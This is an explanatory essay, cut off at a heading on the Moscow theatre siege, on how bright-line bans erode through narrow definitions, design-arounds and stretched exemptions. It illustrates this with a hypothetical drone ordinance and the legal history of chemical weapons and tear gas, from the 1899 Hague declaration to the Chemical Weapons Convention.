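# How bright-line technology prohibitions are eroded by redefinition and exemptions

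## What a bright-line prohibition is, and how one can erode

A bright-line prohibition forbids a thing or an act outright, without weighing advantages and disadvantages in each case. Governments have written such rules for poison gas, lasers built to blind, anti-personnel mines and live facial recognition in public places, and some AI companies have set similar limits on what armed forces may do with their models. Some such bans have held for decades. Others erode, which means they stay in force on paper while people keep doing much of what the drafters meant to stop. This happens when officials read a key word narrowly, a manufacturer builds a product that falls just outside the definition, or an exemption spreads until it covers the ordinary case. Erosion differs from plain rule-breaking because the people responsible can usually claim, somewhat plausibly, to be obeying the rule.

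### Rules, standards and the appeal of a blunt line

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that the two differ in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. With a speed limit, the legislature works out once what speed is safe on a given road, whereas a standard leaves every driver to work it out, and then a judge to do so again. Rules therefore take more work to create than standards, but less to follow and apply.

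Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people need to know what it requires. Suppose a detailed rule costs a town $20,000 more to write than a vague standard, but saves each person who consults it $10 worth of advice or thought. The rule has paid for itself after 2,000 consultations. It may never do so if the conduct it covers is rare and different each time. Kaplow also concluded that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires with little expense or effort.

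Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguished how precise a rule is from when its content is settled. Tax schedules and bright lines are both settled in advance, but a tax schedule is enormously detailed, while a bright line has hardly any detail. A bright line therefore catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, and evaders look for the harmful conduct it misses.

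Legal costs alone don't explain why blunt limits are so common in war. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took this agreement to be largely tacit and asked what other agreement the two sides could have reached without talking. The alternatives included allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, only from a vehicle or projectile, or only with warning. Some of these made sense, and Schelling thought many might have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But to agree on "some gas" without talking, each side would have had to guess how much the other would allow, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" left very little to guess.

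Schelling concluded that tacit limits need to differ in kind from the alternatives. He imagined a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent. If the negotiator retreats to 50, he can hold firm there. If he retreats to 49, the other side assumes he will keep conceding, because he has no reply to the question "If not here, where?" An army that has fired gas once, at soldiers and with warning, is in the same position as the negotiator at 49, since its next use of gas would differ only in degree.

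Scharre and Lamberth (2022) came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* after reviewing attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards. They found that agreements with a clear focal point worked better, and that ambiguous ones risked a slide into widespread use. They also ranked a weapon's military value above every other influence on whether states want to restrain it. A ban may therefore have lasted because few armies wanted the weapon, rather than because the ban was well drafted.

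Even a rule as simple as "no gas" depends on what counts as gas, and governments disputed for decades whether tear gas did. Schelling recognized that bargainers could exploit this kind of ambiguity. In a footnote, he advised those who dislike the obvious outcome to confuse the issue and "find multiple definitions for all the terms," so that the outcome no longer stands out.

### The parts of a ban

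For example, suppose residents of a small town complain that drones are filming them in Riverside Park, and the council passes an ordinance: "No person may fly a drone in Riverside Park, except the fire service in an emergency. The parks department shall settle any question about the meaning of these words."

The ordinance has five parts. It specifies an object (a drone) and an act (flying one in the park). It binds a set of people (everyone within the town's jurisdiction). It exempts one user in one circumstance, and it gives someone the authority to decide what its words mean.

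Drafters easily neglect that last part, though legal philosophers have argued about it since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule against vehicles in a park. Schauer (2008) retraced the dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. Fuller answered with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller insisted that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

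This disagreement matters when a ban is under pressure. If Hart was right, the ordinance covers an ordinary camera drone whatever the parks department would prefer, and the department has real discretion only over unusual cases, such as a paper glider with a lens taped to it. If Fuller was right, the department must consider the ordinance's purpose every time, so it has discretion over the clear cases too. An official who reasons from purpose can then apply the ban to a disguised drone, but can also exempt an ordinary one.

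### Six ways to define the object

The council has not yet defined "drone". Drafters of technology bans have used six kinds of definition, often combining them, and each kind has a typical weakness.

| Kind of definition | How the ordinance might read | Weakness to expect |
|---|---|---|
| List: names the banned items one by one | "the models named in Annex A" | Manufacturers can bring out new models faster than the council can add them. |
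| Purpose test: covers anything held or used for a forbidden purpose | "any flying device kept or used to film visitors" | The owner can profess another purpose, and the enforcer then has to prove the real one. |
| Design-intent test: turns on what a thing was specifically designed to do | "any device specifically designed to film people from the air" | The maker can present the banned function as a by-product of a permitted one. |
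| Effects test: turns on what a thing does, whatever its maker intended | "any device that records visitors from above" | It catches things the council never had in mind, such as a security camera on a lamp post, and so creates demand for exemptions. |
| Numerical threshold: turns on a measured quantity | "any unmanned aircraft of 250 grams or more" | Engineers can build to 249 grams, and better components may soon fit the whole banned function under the line. |
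| Capability test: turns on what a system can do, sometimes together with whether safeguards prevent it | "any device able to identify a face from 50 metres, unless a reliable lock prevents it" | The answer depends on how hard the tester tries and on who judges the lock. |

### Five routes of erosion

Suppose a film company wants to keep working in the park. It first tries relabelling, listing the same drone as an "aerial tripod" on its application form. This succeeds only if whoever reads the form accepts the new name.

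The council responds by defining a drone as any unmanned aircraft weighing 250 grams or more. Within months, a manufacturer is selling a 249-gram model with the same camera. This is a design-around, a product altered just enough to fall outside a definition while keeping most of the banned function.

The fire service, meanwhile, uses its exemption in spring to fly over the park and look for a lost child. By summer it is flying to train for emergencies, and by autumn it hovers over every concert because an emergency could happen at any of them. The rule's wording has not changed, but the exemption now covers routine surveillance of crowds.

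Other people can avoid the ordinance by changing where the filming happens, who does it or when. One operator flies over the river, a metre outside the park boundary, and points the camera into the park. Another gets the footage from the state police, whom a town council cannot bind. A third flies at five in the morning and argues that the park doesn't count as a park while its gates are locked.

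Then the film company asks the parks department whether a machine on a string is "flying". The department, which collects a fee for every film shoot, rules that a tethered machine hovers and that hovering isn't flying. Interpretation by an interested party is probably the most dangerous of the five routes, because the same office can also allow the others, for example by accepting the "aerial tripod" or agreeing that training is an emergency. A ruling like this is a redefinition when it changes how the key word is understood, whether or not the text changes.

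A result proved by Katz and Sandroni (2022) in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* suggests that better drafting cannot close every route around a prohibition. They modelled a legal system as a function that takes the options open to a person and returns the legal ones. For example, someone under deadly attack may not kill if they can escape, but may kill if the only alternative is to die. A person who arranges beforehand to have no escape has therefore made an illegal act legal without breaking any law. Katz and Sandroni call this manipulation by contraction. Manipulation by expansion instead adds an option that changes the legal status of another. They showed that a legal system prevents both only if it amounts to a single ranking of every conceivable act and always requires the highest-ranked act available. They argued that no reasonable legal system works this way, because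 law has to respond to how much harm each option does and to whom. Rules against evasion face the same difficulty and can have only limited success.

The result is less discouraging for bright lines than for law in general. A flat ban alone satisfies the condition, since it sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and removing one permitted act doesn't make a forbidden one legal while another permitted act remains. A conditional exemption can violate the condition. If the fire service may fly drones only when no crew can reach the spot on foot, it can make flying lawful by cutting its foot crews. The model also takes the description of each act as given, so it doesn't cover the dispute over whether an aerial tripod is a drone.

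### Telling erosion from its neighbours

A teenager who flies a drone over the duck pond and pays the fine has violated the ordinance openly, and its meaning is intact. If the council votes to repeal it, or a state withdraws from a treaty by giving notice, the ban ends in public, and voters or other states know whom to blame. With erosion there may be no such moment. Buzas (2017), in *Evading international law*, studied the deliberate form of it among states, which keep the letter of an obligation and violate its purpose so as to shrink the obligation in an arguably legal way. He called such evasion a false positive: it looks like compliance and can have the effect of a violation. An inspector who counted illegal flights in Riverside Park that autumn might find none. (Erosion need not be deliberate, though. The fire service may have drifted into its concert patrols without anyone planning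 it.)

Honest clarification is harder to distinguish from erosion. If someone asks whether a child's kite is a drone and the parks department says no, the answer improves the ban. Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, offered a useful test for how people respond to a prohibition. People who change what they do to avoid a penalty have sometimes just been deterred, as the law intended. The law has failed only if the new activity undermines its aims as much as the old one did. If the film company switches to a silent balloon with a camera, the ordinance has failed, because residents complained about being filmed, though it would have succeeded if their complaint had been about noise. But the council never wrote down the ordinance's purpose, so the film company will say it was to reduce noise.

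Disputes over meaning do not always harm a ban. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared six contested international norms, including the prohibition of torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the norms on privateering and the slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims. They stayed robust when the dispute was only about how to apply them, provided that it did not become permanent. That proviso matters here because a party that redefines a word presents itself as arguing about application. A clarification is more likely to be in good faith if the interpreter has nothing to gain from it, publishes the reasons, applies them to everyone, and still prohibits the function that the ban was aimed at.

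### When a definition has resisted circumvention

If nobody wanted to fly a drone in the park, ten years without incident are little evidence that the ordinance works. A definition has resisted circumvention only if someone with a motive tried to get around it and the wording either made the attempt fail or made it public. Under the effects test in the table, using a 249-gram drone to avoid the ban fails because the drone records visitors from above, whatever its weight. The wording makes an attempt public if, for example, the exemption covers only "a search for a named missing person", so the fire service has to ask the council for a public vote before it can patrol concerts. Even if the fire service wins the vote, the wording has worked because opponents had a chance to object. If drones stay away only because the mayor hates them and would have them seized under any pretext, the definition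 isn't what keeps them out.

Drafters who want to pass this test face tradeoffs. Buell found a serious fault in each of the usual responses to evasion. Tolerating it is a mistake when much of the harmful activity is at the margin of the rule or moves there. Issuing one narrow rule after another is expensive and can leave the law lagging behind evasion. Broad standards cover people who don't deserve punishment and give enforcers too much discretion. He preferred that courts identify evaders directly by examining the actor's state of mind. That suits his subjects, criminal and corporate law, where a court can compel testimony and obtain company emails. It is harder to see this working between states, which often have no court with those powers.

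### Why bans have exemptions at all

A good ban can have exemptions. A council that refused the fire service its exemption might never have found a majority for the ordinance, and if it had, the first lost child could well have led to the ordinance's repeal. Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, observes that all treaties, from human rights to trade, include formal exceptions, and that the difficulty is allowing flexibility while preventing its abuse.

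Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, formalized the argument. In their model, governments set trade barriers repeatedly without knowing how much political pressure they will face at home next time. An escape clause lets a government depart from its obligations temporarily when the pressure is unusually high, provided it accepts a burden that the parties agreed on beforehand. Agreements with such a clause are easier to reach and last longer. In a later version of the study, Rosendorff and Milner also granted that escape clauses are likely to erode an agreement's credibility, so the argument depends on setting the burden at the right level. A fire service that had to publish a report and answer to the council after every flight would bear a burden of this kind. The exemption in Riverside Park has no time limit and imposes no burden on its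 users, so the model does not support it.

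## Chemical weapons: a purpose test backed by lists

Governments first tried to ban poison gas in 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, with a one-sentence prohibition. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties agree to give up "projectiles" whose "sole object" is "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases."

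The declaration covered only "projectiles", so it arguably did not ban releasing a cloud of gas from the ground. Because spreading gas had to be a projectile's "sole object", the ban also arguably excluded shells that carried explosive as well. But a gas shell needs some explosive to burst open, and the declaration did not specify how much would amount to a second object. Britain's notice of accession, in the treaty records of its foreign ministry, the FCDO (1907), quotes an English version without "sole", which would have made a mixed shell harder to defend.

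According to *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, an account of the 1899 meeting, only the United States voted against the gas declaration, and Britain agreed on condition that everyone else did. The account also records a warning from an American delegate, Captain Crozier, about rifle bullets that applied to gas as well. The conference was about to ban bullets that expand in the body, and its draft gave details of their metal jackets as examples. Crozier pointed out that a designer could make part of the jacket too thin to work, or build a bullet that tumbled inside the wound. He saw "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details." He wanted to ban any bullet crueller than necessary to put a man out of action. But that wording left room to argue about what was necessary. Britain, which supported him, wanted to keep its expanding Dum Dum bullet and was already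 arguing that its soldiers needed it.

### Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along about six kilometres of front. The cloud reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured about 5,000 (Friedrich and James, 2017, *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*). Germany argued early on that gas from canisters did not come from a projectile and so did not break the Hague rules. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) calls this claim hair-splitting. Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the German gas programme, used both gaps when he told a committee of the German parliament in the early 1920s that the German attacks had used either no shells or shells that contained explosive as well as gas.

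The British government interpreted the declaration according to its purpose. Four weeks after Ypres, a minister, Mr Tennant, conceded in Parliament that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said the ban was obviously aimed at the spreading of gas and not at the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915). That September, Britain retaliated by releasing chlorine from its own cylinders at the battle of Loos.

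The loose wording gave Germany a defence, but tighter wording would probably have changed that defence more than it changed the war. Friedrich and James recount that Haber would have preferred to fire the chlorine in artillery shells and proposed cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. France had already fired rifle grenades filled with an irritant in August 1914, and Germany had tried irritant shells in January 1915. A separate Hague rule prohibited poison and poisoned weapons without mentioning projectiles. All the major powers had ratified it, Mattox notes, but it restrained nobody either. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition that Germany fired and about a third of what France fired. The German parliamentary committee concluded that both sides had come to regard the Hague rules as obsolete. This finding suited Germany, but the ammunition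 figures are consistent with it.

### From the means to the purpose

At a conference in Washington in 1922, a subcommittee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because industry was using several war gases in growing quantities. The experts favored prohibiting the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The Trench's history *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how the American delegation overrode its own experts and won agreement to a flat ban on using gas in war. The Washington treaty failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 adopted its wording, which covered "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything analogous. This wording did not limit the ban to projectiles or to weapons whose sole object was to spread gas.

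The protocol banned only the use of gas, so armies could still make and store it. To ban those too, drafters had to distinguish between a factory and an arsenal that might hold the same chemical, which the experts in Washington had failed to do. Technical committees of the League of Nations spent several years developing a purpose test, now called the general purpose criterion, which makes each chemical lawful or unlawful depending on what its holder intends to do with it. The test first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s. Governments later built it into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

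### How the 1993 definition works

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping or using chemical weapons. Deciding whether something is a chemical weapon under Article II takes three steps.

The first question is whether the substance is a toxic chemical. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as anything whose chemical action on living things can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals", whatever its origin and wherever it was made. This definition is broad enough to include chlorine, many pesticides and many hospital drugs.

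The second step is the purpose. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The double negative matters, as Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) explains, because it makes prohibition the default. The holder needs a permitted purpose, and the treaty recognizes four kinds:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
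- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The third step checks the claimed purpose against the facts. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Suppose a defence ministry says it keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks. A few grams would fit that explanation, but fifty tonnes would be a chemical weapon even if the ministry were sincere about its purpose.

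The convention also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. This is a design-intent test, but the purpose test doesn't depend on it, because the treaty defines chemicals, munitions and equipment as weapons "together or separately". A drum of poison therefore counts as a weapon without a shell, as does an empty shell built for poison. Both of Haber's arguments fail under this definition. A cylinder of chlorine meant for enemy trenches is a chemical weapon before anyone opens it, and adding explosive to a gas shell doesn't make the gas inside lawful.

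### What the schedules do

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments and companies have to declare and what inspectors routinely check. People often mistake these lists for the ban. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the lists, repeats the treaty's statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

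The lists sort chemicals roughly by how much risk they pose to the treaty and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons, and have little or no other use. The treaty allows a state to hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined for permitted purposes, which gives "types and quantities" a numerical limit. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene, which both sides used in the First World War and which chemical companies still need.

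The drafters took some care to make the lists hard to design around. Many entries use a general formula to cover a whole family of related molecules, so a chemist who changes one part of a listed molecule may well produce another listed molecule. The OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended treating variants of a listed chemical as listed when they differ from it only in their isotopes or the spatial arrangement of their atoms, even if they have a different registry number or none.

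Chlorine is on none of the schedules. It seems to meet the main criteria for Schedule 3, since it has been used as a weapon and is produced commercially in enormous quantities. It was probably left off because listing it would bring much of the world's chemical industry under the schedule's rules to control a substance found at ordinary waterworks. If the ban covered only scheduled chemicals, it would have made the weapon used at Ypres legal.

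### Chlorine in Syria

The Syrian civil war tested that distinction. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of chemical weapons, but reports of chlorine attacks began the following year. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council took up a report by the organization's investigators, who had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, including a chlorine cylinder dropped on a hospital. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) notes that the OPCW's staff had never formally accused a member state in this way. In January 2023, the investigators reached the same conclusion about an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, when a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders and killed 43 people.

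The investigators only had to establish that somebody had released chlorine to hurt people, because the definition covers toxic chemicals used for that purpose whether or not they are on a list. Syria's government denied carrying out the attacks and did not base its defence on chlorine being a lawful industrial product. German officials, by contrast, had been able to admit the facts of Ypres and argue about the wording.

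This counts as resisting circumvention, because the wording left a government that used an unlisted chemical no defense except denial. It didn't protect the people in Douma, though. Syria kept using chlorine for years while Russia shielded it in the UN Security Council, and the convention's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. A sound definition could settle whether the attacks counted as chemical weapons use, but enforcing the ban depended on governments that disagreed about Syria.

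### The Novichok listing

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents with perhaps more than 100 members. For two decades, none of them appeared on any of the treaty's schedules. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a NATO workshop, pointed out that the treaty's definitions cover all toxic chemicals and that nobody had ever meant the schedules to be complete, so some observers were incorrect to see the omission as a hole in the ban.

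In March 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia's denials shifted, but Arms Control Law identified one consistent position, that states had to declare only toxic chemicals "produced" for use in warfare, and observed that Russia was placing the schedules at the centre of the prohibition. This attempted redefinition would have turned a purpose test into a list without amending the treaty. It did not gain acceptance. OPCW experts went to Salisbury to help identify an unlisted chemical, and their laboratories confirmed the British findings within weeks.

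Even so, governments decided to put the Novichoks on Schedule 1. Article XV of the convention makes this easier than an ordinary amendment, which any member can defeat by voting against it. For a technical change to the schedules, a member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to assess it. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal. If the council supports the change and no member objects in the following 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. The whole process should take about a year, unless a member objects, in which case the full conference of member states decides.

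The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and the council recommended them in January 2019. Russia had meanwhile proposed a longer list, which the council declined to support. An objection then stopped the first proposal from being approved automatically, so the two sides had to bargain. Russia dropped a group of chemicals that the others would not accept, and in November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals without a vote, listing the two families and further chemicals chosen by Russia. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning, and were the first that members had made to the schedules.

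The updated schedules were out of date within weeks. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW's laboratories found that it resembled two of the new entries but was not itself on the schedules. Using it would have evaded a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, which applies whether or not a chemical is listed.

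### What a missing entry costs

Whether a chemical is listed does make a difference to inspectors. Besides the plants that handle listed chemicals, the OPCW inspects some of the many factories that make unlisted ones. Pearson quotes the treaty's instruction that these visits aim in particular to verify "the absence of any Schedule 1 chemical". Before June 2020, inspectors could have verified that absence at a factory making Novichoks, because Novichoks were not yet on Schedule 1. Participants at the workshop also asked whether the 24 hours allowed for such a visit were long enough.

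Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, show the same problem on a larger scale. The OPCW's scientific advisers have named nine toxins that matter most for investigations of alleged use, but only ricin and saxitoxin are on the schedules. Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Toxin and bioregulator weapons*, urged members to consider adding the other seven, which include botulinum toxin. Making any of them as a weapon is already illegal. But producers of unscheduled toxins don't have to report production as ricin producers do, so an illegal programme is less likely to be discovered before someone uses the toxin.

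Lists can also mislead the people who are supposed to obey the ban. Crowley and Dando describe a 2018 paper by scientists at an Asian country's defence research establishment who had apparently read the Biological Weapons Convention as a list. The scientists reasoned that it had banned most of the known disease agents, so it was necessary to look for new ones in stinging plants for use as a "future bio-weapon for self-defence purposes". But that convention also has a general purpose criterion, so it already covered whatever they might find.

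### Can anyone verify a purpose?

Critics of purpose tests object that inspectors can measure chemicals but not intentions. A government caught with something suspicious will say it was studying defences, and defensive research often looks just like the early stages of a weapons programme. Crowley and Dando had this problem when they reviewed published work on toxins by military researchers in one country in the Americas. That country is far more open than many others, but they still could not determine what some of the work was for.

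The convention's "types and quantities" condition lets inspectors judge a chemical's purpose from things they can see, such as how much of it a site holds and whether the site has filling equipment that no pesticide plant would need. This works well for a stockpile large enough for war but badly for a laboratory, where a few grams are consistent with almost any stated purpose and may be all an assassin needs. Outside Schedule 1, which has a one-tonne limit, members have never agreed how to apply the condition in practice, and Crowley and Dando asked them to start negotiating guidelines.

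A list alone would be easier to verify, but only because it would cover less. Inspectors could certify that a factory contains no listed chemicals without ruling out unlisted ones, which a careful cheat would make. The convention achieves more by combining a list with a purpose test, since the schedules give inspectors a manageable job and the purpose test bans unlisted chemicals intended for weapons.

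The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. Once the OPCW has authorized the inspection, the host can restrict access to parts of the site but can't refuse the visit. Arms Control Law noted that no member had ever requested one by the time the Skripals were poisoned, when the convention had been in force for almost 21 years.

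## Tear gas and the law-enforcement exception

Police took an interest in tear gas before the First World War. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) describes how French police looked for a less bloody way to remove better-armed gangsters who barricaded themselves in buildings and fought to the last bullet. Armies began using irritants in 1914, and governments have argued ever since about whether a ban on gas in war covers a chemical that police use at home.

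### "Other" gases or "similar" ones

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has equally authoritative English and French texts. The English text bans "other gases", which seems to include tear gas. The French text uses *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other", so it bans suffocating gases, poisonous gases and gases similar to them. Whether tear gas is similar enough to be covered is a matter of opinion.

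In 1930, Britain told the commission preparing a world disarmament conference that it read the Geneva Protocol as banning tear gas, and France agreed. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that many governments would hesitate to give up using tear gas against an enemy when they used it on their own people. The United States was not bound by the protocol, which it had signed but not ratified.

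Forty years later, Britain partly reversed itself. Police in Northern Ireland had fired CS, a newer tear gas, in August 1969. In February 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that the government still held its 1930 view that the protocol covered the older tear gases, but that CS was so much less harmful that it fell outside the ban. The protocol's text had not changed, so this was a redefinition, and Britain had an interest in making it. Britain didn't need the new reading to use CS in Northern Ireland, because the protocol applied only to war. Ministers may have wanted to avoid using at home a gas they called illegal on the battlefield, or to avoid condemning the United States, which was using CS in Vietnam.

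### Vietnam and the American order

American officials first presented tear gas in Vietnam as riot control. In March 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk said troops would use it in situations resembling riots, where fighters had mixed with civilians, and denied that this was gas warfare. By the end of the decade, American forces had used several thousand tonnes of CS tear gas, much of it in ordinary combat. They used it to clear tunnels and bunkers and to drive soldiers into the open, where artillery and aircraft could kill them. American aircraft also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide to strip forest cover and destroy crops.

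The United States maintained that the protocol covered neither kind of chemical. Arms Control Law doesn't consider this opportunistic, because American officials had taken the same view of non-lethal gas since the 1920s. They also had a serious humanitarian argument. A soldier who suspects that civilians are hiding in a tunnel may have to choose between tear gas and explosives, and tear gas is less likely to kill them. But troops in Vietnam often used the gas to make the enemy easier to shoot. Soldiers under a drifting cloud also can't immediately tell which gas it is and may retaliate with something worse, which is a practical reason to prefer Schelling's "no gas" to "some gas".

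In December 1969, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution stating that the protocol covered any chemical used in international conflict for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The vote was 80 to 3, with the United States, Australia and Portugal against and 36 abstentions. Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, so the vote didn't settle the dispute.

The United States finally ratified the protocol in 1975, after President Gerald Ford had agreed to limit both practices by Executive Order 11850. The order renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot control agents in war "except in defensive military modes to save lives", and gave four examples:

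- controlling riots in areas under American military control, including riots by prisoners of war;
- situations in which an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack;
- rescuing downed aircrew, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The president had to approve any such use in advance. The order narrowed the exemption in practice by ruling out much of what American troops had done in Vietnam. But Ford presented it as national policy and did not concede that the protocol covered tear gas. The order also introduced its examples with "such as", so uses it did not list could still qualify.

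### What the 1993 convention settled

The Chemical Weapons Convention answered the old question about tear gas in Article I(5), in which each party undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare." The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that the convention's definition of a toxic chemical excludes herbicides because it covers only harm to humans and animals. The preamble merely recognizes that other agreements prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare.

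Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention separately bans the use of riot control agents in war. This separate treatment gave officials a basis for arguing that the agents were not chemical weapons at all. The American negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate in 1994 that this was why the convention defined them separately. On this view, an army could not fire CS shells in war but could make and store as many as it liked. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith disagreed in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They pointed out that anything that disables people causes "temporary incapacitation", so every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical and the general purpose criterion applies to it. Howitzer shells filled with CS have no plausible police use, so a stockpile of them is a stockpile of chemical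 weapons. The three thought the drafters had almost certainly added Article I(5) to prevent a repeat of the American argument about the Geneva Protocol.

In 2010, researchers at an arms fair in Cape Town found a Turkish state-owned company promoting a 120 mm mortar round filled with CS tear gas, with a range of about eight kilometres. Crowley (2016) recounts in *Perilous Paths* that Turkey's ambassador to the OPCW later confirmed that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited such rounds, and that Turkey reported destroying its remaining stock. Russian companies had reportedly developed a much wider variety of munitions for irritants, including a 500-kilogram cluster bomb, but Crowley could not establish whether production had continued after 2009.

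### The word "including"

The exception is in Article II(9)(d), which lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the permitted purposes. The convention doesn't define law enforcement, so governments can disagree about which chemicals and operations the exception covers.

On the wide reading, "including" introduces an example. Riot control is one kind of law enforcement, so there must be others, such as freeing hostages, and police may use other chemicals for them. The convention specifies the properties of riot control agents but not those of other law-enforcement chemicals, and it specifically rules out only those on Schedule 1. The drafters also knew that the exception would cover more than tear gas. Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994), in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, report that one negotiating state needed to protect its practice of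 executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. The American statute implementing the treaty, as published by OpenJurist, exempts "any law enforcement purpose" and explicitly mentions capital punishment.

Supporters of the narrow reading rely on the condition that "types and quantities" must suit the purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued that, except for executions, a chemical is of a suitable type only if it meets the definition of a riot control agent. States must also tell the OPCW which chemicals they hold for riot control, but need not declare other law-enforcement chemicals. It would be strange to require disclosure of tear gas but not of something stronger, though this gap may have been an accident. *“Law Enforcement” and the CWC* (2002), an editorial in the journal that Meselson and Perry Robinson founded, attributes it to a negotiating deadline in August 1992.

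The treaty's wording seems to favor the wide reading of which chemicals are allowed. The narrow reading applies the treaty's definition of riot control agents to all law enforcement, then makes an exception for executions that the text doesn't mention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposed a more defensible middle position to the treaty's members. It argued that the more toxic a chemical is, and the harder it is to control the dose each person receives, the less likely it is to be of a type consistent with law enforcement. This excludes most dangerous agents without adding a tear-gas-only limit that isn't in the treaty.

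The narrow reading is much stronger on which operations count as law enforcement. An early draft permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control", and the final text dropped the first "domestic". This suggests that some policing abroad qualifies, such as keeping order in occupied territory. But if a government could call a civil war "law enforcement" because the rebels were breaking its laws, the ban on gas in war would restrict very little. Chayes, Meselson and Smith therefore proposed that law enforcement should cover only places and people over which a state has legal power to enforce its laws, and never an act that would otherwise count as a method of warfare. United Nations forces would need specific authorization.

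The United States tested the boundary almost immediately. When the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, it stipulated that American forces could use riot control agents, even against combatants, in three settings: peacetime operations in a conflict to which the United States was not a party, peacekeeping with the host's consent, and peacekeeping authorized by the Security Council. It also forbade the president to change Executive Order 11850. That August, American helicopters dropped tear gas on a crowd in the Bosnian town of Brcko during clashes with NATO-led peacekeepers. Dispersing a crowd is recognizably a police task, but these forces were abroad and under military command, and members were unsure how far the word "domestic" restricted the law-enforcement exception.

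Arms Control Law concluded in 2017 that the United States had not used these terms again and had in effect joined the international consensus. Crowley was less reassured, citing allegations that American forces had used riot control agents to clear caves in Afghanistan and that Turkish forces had used them against Kurdish fighters. No government had publicly challenged either case at the OPCW.

### The Moscow theatre siege

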